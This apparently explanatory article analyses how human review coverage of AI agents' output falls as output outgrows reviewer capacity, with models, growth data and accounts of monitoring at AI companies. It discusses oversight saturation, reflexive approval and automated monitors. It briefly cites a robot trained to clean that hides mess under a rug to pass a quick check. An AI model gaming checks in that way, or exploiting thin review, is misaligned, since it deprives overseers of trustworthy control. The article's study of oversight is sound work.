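# How review coverage falls when AI output grows faster than people can check it

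## What is review coverage, and why might AI growth lower it?

Review coverage is the share of AI-produced work that a person checks. It matters most for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An organisation can run more agents by paying for more computing time, and the agents keep working overnight. But the people responsible for the results read about as fast as they did ten years ago. Once there is more work than they have time to check, some of it goes into use unchecked.

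Software gives the clearest examples, because programmers already routinely reviewed one another's work and their tools keep a record of it. In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI began building a product on the condition that no human would type any of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all of it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that after five months the project had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, with three engineers directing the agents at the start. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a programmer normally submits for review before merging it into the product. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day.

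As output rose, the team's bottleneck became "human QA capacity" (QA, or quality assurance, means checking that software does what it should). The engineers responded by making human review of pull requests optional, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing. Lopopolo concedes that this would be irresponsible on a slower team, but defends it because corrections take little effort when agents write them, while waiting loses too much time. That is a reasonable defence for an internal product with hundreds of users. It would be much weaker for payroll software or a medical device, where a mistake can cause harm before anyone corrects it.

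### Volume, capacity and the ratio between them

Output volume is the amount of work AI produces in a given period. People measure it in tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word), completed tasks, pull requests, or agent hours (one agent running for one hour).

Review coverage can vary greatly depending on the unit used to measure it. Suppose agents submit ten pull requests in a day, nine of 20 lines each and one of 2,000 lines, and an engineer reads the nine short ones. She has covered 90% of the pull requests but about 8% of the lines. Counting the agents' individual steps lowers coverage further. Single Codex runs on the OpenAI team often last more than six hours, and an engineer who reads the finished pull request has seen almost none of the plans, commands and failed attempts that led to it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026),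 in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that those intermediate steps need supervision too, since an agent can delete a file or expose private data well before there is a finished product to inspect.

The unit of review can also be larger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes examining whole "contributions", such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained. Each contribution may contain many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs, so a laboratory could examine a large share of its contributions while its engineers read a small share of the code.

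Review capacity is the amount of work that the available people can check in the same period. The simplest way to compare it with output is to put both in hours. Capacity is then the number of reviewers $R$ times the hours $h$ that each can give to review. The load is the volume $V$ times the human time $t$ that each item needs. Coverage is capacity divided by load, with a limit of one, because nobody can check more than everything:

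$$\text{coverage} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{capacity}}{\text{load}}\right) = \min\left(1, \frac{R \times h}{V \times t}\right)$$

(Counting capacity in items, as reviewers times hours times items checked per hour, and dividing by $V$ gives the same number.)

Three engineers at 3.5 pull requests each produce 10.5 a day. If each engineer had two hours a day for review and a proper check took one hour, coverage would be

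$$\min\left(1, \frac{3 \times 2}{10.5 \times 1}\right) \approx 0.57$$

The two hours and the one hour are invented for the example; only the pull requests come from the OpenAI team.

Below the limit, extra output doesn't lower coverage. With five pull requests a day, the same engineers would check everything and have an hour left over. Above six a day, each additional pull request adds one that nobody checks. AI growth is likely to lower coverage mainly because $V$ can rise as fast as an organisation can start agents, whereas $R$ rises by hiring and training people, and the working day limits $h$. How quickly coverage falls depends on how fast output and review capacity grow.

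The ratio is an upper limit on coverage. A team reaches it only if reviewers spend every available hour on review, never check the same item twice and leave nothing waiting for the next day. Actual coverage can be well below this limit, and where review is optional, it may depend little on capacity.

An organisation whose review load exceeds its capacity can reduce the load, add capacity or choose which actions people review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer. When the load exceeds that limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The report also suggests sending only risky or irreversible actions to people and leaving the rest to automated rules, which lowers overall coverage but keeps it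 high where errors would do the most harm.

A review gate is a stricter arrangement in which nobody may use or release work until someone has reviewed it. Coverage of released work therefore stays at 100%, and any work beyond what reviewers can check waits in a backlog. The OpenAI team has very few gates of any kind.

### Reading and verifying

Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from $t$, the time per item, because "checking" a pull request can mean either reading it or verifying it. Reading means going through the changed lines and judging whether they look right. To verify that they are right, a reviewer may also have to run tests, start the program and click through it, or measure something. For example, the OpenAI engineers require Codex to ensure that a service starts in under 800 milliseconds. To confirm that it does, a person or program has to start the service and time it,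 because reading the code isn't enough.

Verifying work also takes longer than reading it outside software. A reviewer might read a ten-page summary of the scientific literature in twenty minutes but need two days to check it against the forty papers it cites. Similarly, a reviewer can read a financial forecast by following its argument, but has to redo the calculation to verify it.

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what the reviewers did. If the three engineers in the example skimmed each pull request in ten minutes instead of checking it for an hour, the load would drop from 10.5 hours to 1.75 and coverage would rise from 57% to 100%, with the same people and output.

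Teams can have machines do some of the checking. Codex starts a separate copy of the application for each change, reproduces the reported bug, records a video of the failure, applies a fix and records a second video of the application working. Watching the videos may take a person a few minutes, where a manual test would have taken an hour. That saving depends on trusting the machine's demonstration, and people seem to give such trust rather freely. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual pieces of a program. Review coverage counts only the checks that people make, unless a figure explicitly includes machine checks.

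### Where the idea comes from

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry in *Science* in May 1960, before any of these systems existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may take longer to understand a machine than the machine takes to finish its task, in which case their criticism comes too late to be useful. He was answering the popular view that people can always interfere with a machine they built. He granted that people might in principle understand any machine they build, but warned that because they act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified."

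In one of his examples, a driver sees a wall but hits it before reacting. In another, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt, with bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped at any time, but he didn't know that he should.

Wiener was writing about checks that come too late, while coverage is the share of output that gets checked. Both problems arise because machines work faster than people can check them, and one easily turns into the other. A reviewer who insists on checking everything falls behind, and can keep up only by skipping some of the output.

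*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea of human attention as a budget into AI safety research. One of its examples is a robot being trained to clean an office. Ideally, the training signal would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so trainers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which the robot can pass by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper named this problem "scalable oversight" and discussed making better use of a "limited oversight budget". One proposed experiment would give a learning system its reward on only a random 10% of its attempts and test whether it could learn nearly as quickly as with all of them. That is a coverage of 10%, chosen deliberately in the hope that the lessons carry over to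 the other 90%. This can work in training because a system can learn from a sample, but when people review finished work, checking one change to a payment system doesn't correct a fault in another.

Over the following years, the term came to cover the difficulty of the work as well as its volume. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the training method in which people rate a model's answers, treats the two separately. It classes mistakes people make from lack of time, attention or care as tractable, and their inability to judge very hard tasks as fundamental, since that persists even with perfect information and plenty of time. The "tractable" label seems right when the amount of work is fixed and an organisation can buy more hours of review, but it is less reassuring if the work keeps growing faster than those hours.

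Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will cause trouble before its difficulty does, because experts may still be able to understand any single change an AI system makes long after they can no longer review them all. They add that they know of no research on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output, as distinct from output that is too hard to judge.

### The statements of 2026

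In 2026 several organisations began to describe the shortage as present or close. The most quoted sentence is from *When AI builds itself*, published in June by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It predicts that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it. Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and a pseudonymous researcher recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

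These are impressions from people inside two companies that sell coding agents, and such companies have a reason to stress how much their agents produce. Admitting that nobody reads the output is less obviously good for sales, so these firsthand remarks deserve some weight, though they can't establish how common the practice is.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026, and found that demand for review exceeded capacity and each reviewer's load roughly doubled. This single company was unusually keen on AI and set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI tools, so most firms have probably felt less strain.

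Reid and colleagues call the condition "oversight saturation" and identify agents producing more work than humans can review as a main cause. Their account draws on research about how people behave under repeated approval requests. Reviewers start to trust the automated output by default, approve it by reflex, and over time may lose the skills that the job requires. If that is right, overload reduces the quality of the checks as well as their number.

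### What coverage is good for, and what it misses

People track review coverage because it measures how much delegated work a person still checks. Many proposals for governing AI depend on this human review. In a 2024 consensus statement, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A laboratory that merges most of its AI-written changes without anyone reviewing them would struggle to claim that it meets this standard.

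Coverage can also change while other measures stay flat. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers undid merged changes at a steady rate even as review shifted from people to machines. A manager who tracked only merged pull requests and reversals would have seen rising output and no sign of trouble.

Records can overstate or understate review coverage. Automated accounts produced about 38% of the review entries in that company's records, and the researchers had to identify and remove those entries before they could tell when a person other than the author first responded. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of agent-written pull requests in popular public projects, found no recorded human involvement in most of them, but cautions that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a comment.

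More importantly, review coverage doesn't measure how carefully the person looked. An approval after five seconds counts the same as one after an hour of testing. He and colleagues found that human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, a shift that coverage doesn't measure. This suggests less careful review but doesn't prove it, since a silent approval may follow a thorough reading. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They propose an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it, without AI help, to an independent auditor.

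Coverage also doesn't measure which items the reviewers chose or whether they could act on what they found. A team that checks the riskiest tenth of its changes may be safer than one that checks a random half. If a reviewer can approve an agent's action but has no authority to stop the agent or reverse what it did, the review raises coverage but adds little control.

For these reasons Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the review load together with the time a reviewer spends on each item, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. They also describe a more direct test of overload. An organisation has people evaluate real cases from its own history with as much time as they need, then compares the result with what reviewers catch at the normal working pace.

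## How does the simplest model turn growth rates into a coverage curve?

The coverage ratio describes a single day or week. The simplest model projects it forward by assuming that output and review capacity each grow at a constant percentage rate, then dividing capacity by output at each later date. Its four inputs are the starting output, the starting capacity, and the growth rate of each.

Suppose a team has thirty reviewers who can each check 20 items a week, for a capacity of 600 items a week. Its agents produce 400 items a week. Output doubles every year and the team hires nobody. (These numbers are invented, and real growth rates vary a great deal. An "item" can be a pull request, a report or anything else that takes about the same time to check.) At the start, the reviewers check everything and have a third of their time left over.

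### From two growth rates to one curve

A quantity that grows by the same percentage each period grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate (Bartlett, 1978, *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*), so something that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 14 years.

Let $L$ be the load and $C$ the capacity, both in items per week, with $L_0$ and $C_0$ for their values at the start. If the load grows at rate $g$ and capacity at rate $k$, then after $t$ years

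$$L(t) = L_0\, e^{gt}, \qquad C(t) = C_0\, e^{kt}$$

Both rates are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every moment and not once a year. Output that doubles in a year therefore has $g = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and not 1. Dividing capacity by load gives

$$\frac{C(t)}{L(t)} = \frac{C_0}{L_0}\, e^{-(g-k)t}$$

While this ratio is above one, the team can check everything and coverage is 100%. Capacity runs out at the date $t^*$ when the ratio has fallen to exactly one. Setting it to one and taking logarithms gives

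$$t^* = \frac{\ln(C_0/L_0)}{g-k}$$

From then on, coverage equals the ratio itself, which simplifies to

$$\text{coverage}(t) = e^{-(g-k)(t-t^*)} \quad \text{for } t > t^*$$

In the example, output reaches 600 items a week at $t^* = \ln 1.5 / \ln 2 \approx 0.58$ years, or about seven months. After one year, output is 800 items a week and coverage is 75%. Coverage falls to 38% after two years and 19% after three, when output is 3,200 items a week.

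The slope depends only on the net growth rate, $g - k$. Once capacity is fully used, coverage halves every net doubling time, $\ln 2/(g-k)$, which is one year here. If capacity grows as fast as output, the net rate is zero and coverage stays where it began. A team that starts with more work than it can check, like the three engineers at 57% in the earlier example, has already passed $t^*$, so its coverage falls from the first day.

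Coverage stays at 100% for seven months, but the reviewers' spare time shrinks throughout. They are busy 67% of the time at the start and 94% after six months. A manager who wants a warning would have to track their spare time, because coverage doesn't fall until none is left.

### What more reviewers buy

Suppose the team doubles its staff to sixty at the start. Coverage falls to any given level $s$ at the time

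$$t_s = \frac{\ln(C_0/L_0) + \ln(1/s)}{g-k}$$

Doubling $C_0$ adds $\ln 2/(g-k)$ to this, whatever $s$ is. So the extra thirty reviewers delay the fall to any given level of coverage by one net doubling time. Full coverage lasts 19 months instead of seven, and coverage falls to 19% after four years instead of three. Halving the time per check has the same effect, since each reviewer can then check twice as many items.

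Bartlett illustrates this arithmetic with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:59, with the bottle half full, they discover three empty bottles and so have four times the space they had before. All four bottles are full at 12:02. The extra bottles bought two more minutes. (Bartlett's bacteria run out of room, whereas AI output can go on growing after reviewers have run out of time, which is why coverage falls.)

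Repeated hiring does better than a single round, but coverage still falls. If the team adds thirty reviewers every year, spread evenly over the year, it can check everything for about two years and four months. Coverage is 75% after three years and 28% after five, when the team has 180 reviewers but would need 640. Coverage falls because thirty people are a smaller percentage of the team each year, while the agents' output keeps doubling.

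Capacity that grows by a steady percentage changes the slope of the coverage curve. If capacity grows by 10% a year, the net doubling time rises from 12 months to about 14, and coverage after three years is 25% instead of 19%. Coverage still falls steeply because 10% is small next to a yearly doubling. The same capacity growth would matter much more if output grew slowly. Achim (2026) reports in *The Verification Bottleneck* that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025. At that rate, coverage would halve every 3.8 years if reviewer capacity stayed flat, and every eight years if it grew by 10% a year.

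### If output grows in a straight line

The model's lowest coverage figures come from exponential growth. If weekly output instead rises by 400 items each year, it reaches 800 after one year, as before, but then 1,200 and 1,600. Review capacity runs out after six months, slightly earlier than with exponential growth, which starts more slowly. Yet coverage after three years is 38%, twice the exponential figure. After ten years it is 14%, compared with 0.15% under exponential growth.

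With linear growth, each halving of coverage takes longer than the last. Coverage reaches 50% after two years, 25% after five and 12.5% after eleven. Extra staff delay the later drops by longer. Doubling the team at the start extends full coverage by 18 months and delays the fall to 50% by three years. A team could stop the decline by adding twenty reviewers a year, enough to check the 400 additional items.

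The kind of growth an organisation has therefore matters a lot, but it is hard to tell from the first year's records. In the example, the two output curves never differ by more than 35 items a week during that year, a gap that ordinary weekly variation could easily hide. By the time the curves have clearly separated, the team with exponential growth is already well short of reviewers.

### Current and cumulative coverage

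After three years, people check 19% of the items that arrive each week. But of everything the agents produced in those three years, people have checked 43%. The first figure is current coverage and the second is cumulative coverage. To get the second, add up all the items that people checked and divide by all the items produced:

$$\frac{\int_0^3 \min(C, L)\,dt}{\int_0^3 L\,dt} = \frac{\frac{400\,(1.5-1)}{\ln 2} + 600\,(3 - 0.585)}{\frac{400\,(8-1)}{\ln 2}} \approx \frac{1{,}738}{4{,}040} \approx 0.43$$

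The first term in the numerator covers the seven months when the team checked everything, and the second covers the remaining time, when it checked 600 items a week. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by 52 weeks gives about 90,000 items checked and 210,000 produced.

| Time since start | Output per week | Current coverage | Produced so far | Checked so far | Cumulative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
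| 7 months | 600 | 100% | 15,000 | 15,000 | 100% |
| 1 year | 800 | 75% | 30,000 | 28,000 | 93% |
| 2 years | 1,600 | 38% | 90,000 | 59,000 | 66% |
| 3 years | 3,200 | 19% | 210,000 | 90,000 | 43% |

Cumulative coverage is higher because it includes the early period, when the team kept up, but it still falls because recent output soon exceeds all earlier output. Bartlett explains this with the chessboard legend, in which a king must put one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Each square needs one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. Likewise, the agents produce more items in the third year (120,000) than in the first two years together (90,000).

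Someone who wants to know how much of a company's code a person has ever read needs cumulative coverage, at least if most of the old code is still in use, while someone deciding whether to trust this week's changes needs current coverage. Averaging over a long period can make current practice look better than it is. Even an average over the third year alone would be 26%, which is higher than coverage at the end of that year, because coverage was still 38% when the year began.

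This calculation assumes that reviewers check items in the week they arrive or not at all, so there is no backlog. It also assumes that reviewers can't save unused hours for later. In the first seven months, they had enough unused hours to check about 3,200 more items, which is roughly only one week's output at the end of the third year.

### Whether the rates hold still

The model assumes that an item always takes the same time to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason to expect roughly this. Liang treats a task as a series of small decisions and argues that any meaningful check has to inspect at least some fraction of them, so checking effort rises in proportion to the size of the output. A better agent may need less inspection per decision, but doubling its output still doubles the effort.

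Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. Total human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to task size for all four kinds of agent, including a much more capable one. These simulations add little support because Liang built the proportionality into them as an assumption. Liang acknowledges this and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping".

Liang's argument compares large and small tasks for a given agent, so even if it is right, checking can still get faster over time. The more capable agent in the simulations needs 0.02 units of checking per decision, against 0.05 for the others. Switching to such an agent would help a team as much as raising its capacity from 600 items a week to 1,500. In the running example, that would delay the fall to any given level of coverage by about 16 months. If improvements like this kept arriving at a steady pace, the time per item would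 fall exponentially, and its rate of decline would count towards $k$.

The review time per item could also rise. In Achim's model of peer review, a broader research project can take more reviewer time even when the reviewer examines it less deeply. The same probably applies to pull requests, so if agents start submitting larger ones, counting pull requests will understate the growth in reviewers' workload.

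The assumption that review capacity stays flat is easier to defend over a few years, because hiring adds hours slowly. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) agree with Bodkin and colleagues that people will run short of hours before they run short of understanding, since "unaugmented human time does not scale with agentic output."

Review capacity can also shrink. In Achim's model, reviewers volunteer more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. Cheaper writing tools help weaker researchers produce papers that resemble stronger ones, which makes it harder for editors to direct attention to the most valuable work. Past some point, reviewers may offer less time, even if editors make the best possible decisions. In the running example, if capacity shrank by 10% a year, coverage would fall to 14% after three years. Achim doesn't estimate how much less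 time reviewers would offer, and the result depends on quality being hard to see. If editors could observe quality directly, cheaper tools would leave reviewers' time the same or increase it.

The model also assumes that overloaded reviewers check some items properly and skip the rest. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers may instead approve by reflex. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, likewise predicts that review becomes "nominal" once volume persistently exceeds slowly growing capacity. Recorded coverage would then fall less than the model implies. This may partly explain why the share of pull requests with a human review fell only from 89% to 68% at the company He and colleagues studied, while reviewers' loads roughly doubled.

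### Adding the checks that machines can do

Liang's argument breaks down where software can do the checking, as with code that has good tests or a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can verify. More output then needs little or no extra human time. The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, builds this into a formula for the share of output that people and machines together can check:

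$$\phi = \min\left\{1,\; m + (1-m)\,\frac{V}{\kappa G}\right\}$$

$G$ is the number of candidate outputs that need checking, which Gan assumes rises as AI becomes more capable. $V$ is the human capacity for verification, not the volume of output as in the earlier coverage ratio. The machine-checkable share, $m$, is the part of the checking that software can do at any volume. The rest takes $\kappa$ units of human capacity per candidate, so the total human load is $\kappa G$. People can handle a fraction $V/(\kappa G)$ of that load. With $m = 0$, the formula reduces to this fraction.

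In Gan's illustration, machines can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. If the number of candidates doubles while human capacity stays the same, machines still check their fifth, but people can handle only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.4$. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at one however much output grew.

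Gan's formula contains no growth rates, but it is easy to combine with the curve derived above:

$$\phi(t) = m + (1-m)\,e^{-(g-k)(t-t^*)} \quad \text{for } t > t^*$$

Suppose machines can take over a fifth of the checking in the running example, and this saves the reviewers a fifth of their work. The reviewers can then keep up with the output for about 11 months instead of seven. After three years, people do 19% of the checking the output needs and machines do 20%, for a total of 39%. After six years, people do 2.3% and the total is 22%. After ten years, the total is still just above 20%, but people contribute only 0.15 percentage points of it.

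So $m$ sets a minimum for the total checked share but not for the human share. Machine checks delay the point at which people can no longer keep up, but after that the human share halves every year as before. An organisation that reports only the combined figure could see it level off at a reassuring 20% while its people check almost none of the output.

The meaning of that 20% depends on how the machine-checkable part is spread over the items. Software might check a fifth of the items completely and skip the rest. Or it might do a fifth of the checking on every item, for instance by testing that a payroll program calculates without crashing, but not that it applies the right tax rules. The formula gives the same number in both cases, but in the second, hardly any item has been completely checked once people run out of time.

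Gan treats human capacity as fixed at the moment output rises, then adds a separate, slower effect on it. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so if AI takes over junior tasks, there may be fewer experienced evaluators later. In an illustrative calculation, half of the eventual decline occurs about two decades after the first smaller group of juniors reaches seniority. If that timing is roughly right, the effect would make little difference to a three-year forecast. Gan stresses that this slower effect is untested. His occupational data don't test the coverage formula either, since they record neither the number of candidates nor the capacity to verify them.

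Gan says the formula describes only a limit on capacity. It leaves out the error rate of unchecked work, so a checked share of 40% could go with very few faults or a great many. It also leaves out how reviewers divide their attention among the candidates and whether the institution records a problem once someone has found it. Gan therefore warns against inferring a falling checked share directly from complaints or retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers. The number of retractions depends on how many papers are faulty, how many of the faults someone notices and how often a journal acts on them. A journal whose reviewers fell far behind could retract fewer papers than before because nobody had found the errors.

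## How fast is AI output growing, and how much of it can people check?

The coverage model uses growth rates for AI output and review capacity. Companies publish several measures of output, including tokens, running agents and pull requests, and researchers track the length of tasks agents can complete. Recent doubling times range from a few weeks to about 18 months, so a coverage forecast depends heavily on which measure it uses. Tokens have the best public record, but pull requests are much closer to what a reviewer has to check. In the little data available, pull requests grow more slowly.

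### Tokens

Google regularly announces how many tokens its models process. According to Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, a speech by the company's chief executive, the monthly total was 9.7 trillion in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. (A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.)

Any two figures in such a series imply a doubling time. If a quantity grows from $N_1$ to $N_2$ over a period $\Delta t$, it doubles every

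$$T = \Delta t \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

Google's total grew 49-fold in the first year, a doubling time of 2.1 months. In the second year it grew 6.7-fold, a doubling time of 4.4 months.

Growth estimates vary widely over shorter periods. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared Google's figures of 980 trillion in June 2025 and 1.3 quadrillion that October, and concluded that growth had slowed. That was right at the time, since the two figures imply a doubling time of about ten months. But from October to the following May, the total doubled every five and a half months. The model, if fitted to the summer of 2025, would have badly underestimated the next winter's totals.

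Google also reports how many tokens go through its API, which customers' own software uses to call the models. This number has grown more steadily. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gives seven billion tokens a minute, and the investor Tunguz quotes over 10 billion from the next quarter's call. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported about 22 billion in July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By late October the figure was nearly 32 billion, according to a company statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Over the year, API use doubled about every five and a half months, and growth in individual quarters implies doubling times of roughly four and a half to six and a half months.

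These figures measure what Google could supply, which may be less than its customers wanted. Pichai said in July that the company was still "supply constrained".

Most of this text was never meant to be reviewed. In May 2026 the API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or some 830 trillion a month, about a quarter of Google's total. Much of the rest comes from consumer products such as AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, which have over 2.5 billion monthly users. The person searching may read the summary, but no organisation assigns anyone to check it.

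Google's internal developer tools account for the part of its token total that is most relevant to code review, and that part is also growing fastest. The tools processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by mid-May, doubling every three or four weeks. The May figure is still only about 3% of all Google's tokens. The growth also covers only about two months, when the company's programmers were adopting a new model and a new version of their coding tool, so it is a poor basis for projecting even to the end of the year.

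### Agents and finished changes

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* gives Anthropic's own figures for August, when about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform and made more than a billion decisions.

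If a person spent ten seconds on each decision, checking a billion decisions would take 2.8 million hours. Someone who reviews for five hours a day, 220 days a year, has about 92 hours a month, so checking them all in a month would take about 30,000 people, or roughly one for every agent.

At Anthropic, software screens every action by AI agents before it happens and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and around 50 cases a week reach a person. These numbers cover monitoring for dangerous or unauthorised behaviour. They leave out the engineers who look at agents' work in the ordinary course of using it, so they don't measure how much of Anthropic's code people review.

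One month's count isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. The same post does give a trend for the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. It doubled about every month, a pace that would take it past 100% before the end of October, so it can't continue. The figure shows how quickly staff handed over existing work, not how quickly the amount of work grew.

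For finished code, the largest count comes from GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share their projects. By mid-2026 it was processing 275 million commits (saved sets of changes, several of which may make up one pull request) a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 2.6 million of them. The article also gives Claude Code's share of public commits as 4.5%, which would mean that only about 58 million of the 275 million were public. If so, outside researchers who want to measure how much code gets reviewed can't see most of it.

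*The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (Danjou, 2026) reports small-scale data on pull requests from Mergify, a company that makes software for merging code. Its engineers each submitted 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, and will average 2.7 in 2026 if the pace so far this year holds. Growth from 2023 to 2025 implies a doubling time of about five years, while the projected jump in 2026 implies 18 months.

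Danjou runs a business that benefits if people believe review is a bottleneck, and elsewhere in the same piece he writes that a developer with AI can produce five or six pull requests a day. His own company's average is half that, which makes the data more persuasive than the claim. The data leave out pull requests opened by automated accounts, so they would miss agents that submit work under their own names. They also don't record whether the pull requests got bigger.

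Unlike token totals, pull requests per engineer already account for hiring at a company where engineers review one another's work, because each new hire adds both an author and a reviewer. Their growth rate is therefore close to the *net* growth rate in the coverage model. At Mergify, each engineer had to review 1.3 pull requests a day in 2023 for every pull request to get one review, and now has to review 2.7. If a review takes an hour, the current load takes a third of the working day.

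At a larger company, He and colleagues found that the load per reviewer doubled over about two years, a figure that also accounts for growth in the number of reviewers. These are only two software companies, but at both the load on each person has been doubling over roughly two or three years, while tokens double in about five months. If capacity per person stays flat, coverage three years after reviewers reach their limit would be 25% with a load that doubles every 18 months, and about 1% with one that doubles every five and a half months.

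Some teams will see much faster growth. Pichai mentions a team working on Google's Chrome browser that is on track to finish a two-year project in three months, by having models restructure the code. Suppose its engineers had expected to spend an hour a day reviewing this code for two years. Fitting the same reviewing into three months takes eight hours a day. (This kind of restructuring is supposed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so existing tests can do an unusually large part of the checking.)

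### The length of tasks

Agents also take on longer tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI model's chance of success from how long the experts took. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent takes.

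*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

The best models have now reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running chart of results, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks last eight hours or more, and METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, says that none is longer than 30 hours. When an agent fails few of the longest tasks, there is little data for fitting the curve used to estimate its time horizon. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos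 Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March, at 16 hours or more, which is too imprecise to show whether the trend has since sped up or slowed down.

Even below that limit, the error bars are wide. The choice of tasks can change a result by a factor of two in either direction, and for recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35%. In a separate note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) says it does not know whether the true horizon of one Claude model was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are similar for software and mathematics, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

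AI agents can take on longer tasks without producing more work in total. An organisation whose agents complete one task a day that would take a person 16 hours has fewer items to review than one whose agents complete twenty one-hour tasks, but the total amount of work is similar. Longer tasks do take more time to check. If verifying a piece of work takes a quarter of the time a person would need to produce it, a reviewer with five hours a day can verify twenty one-hour tasks, or one 16-hour task with an hour to spare. She checks far fewer items when the tasks are longer, but her capacity is still 20 hours of human work a day.

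The figure of a quarter is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If verification takes a tenth of production time, she can check 50 hours of work a day. If she has to redo the task to check it, she covers only five hours, and the agent has saved her no time. The ratio probably varies a lot between tasks. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a program now opens a file it used to reject, but she may have to repeat most of an analysis of a year's sales data to confirm that it used the right records.

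| Measure | Period | Change | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google tokens, all products | May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 to 480 trillion a month | 2.1 months |
| Google tokens, all products | May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 to 3,200 trillion a month | 4.4 months |
| Google tokens, API only | October 2025 to October 2026 | 7 to 32 billion a minute | 5.5 months |
| Google tokens, internal developer tools | March to May 2026 | 0.5 to 3 trillion a day | 3 to 4 weeks |
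| Task length at 50% success | since 2024 | up to 16 hours or more | 3 months |
| Pull requests per engineer, Mergify | 2025 to 2026 | 1.7 to 2.7 a day | 18 months |

### Why tokens overstate the review load

A token total counts everything a model processes, including text that people gave it. An agent working on a program first reads the existing code. It then works in steps, and at each step the model usually reprocesses the code, the instructions, and the results of earlier commands.

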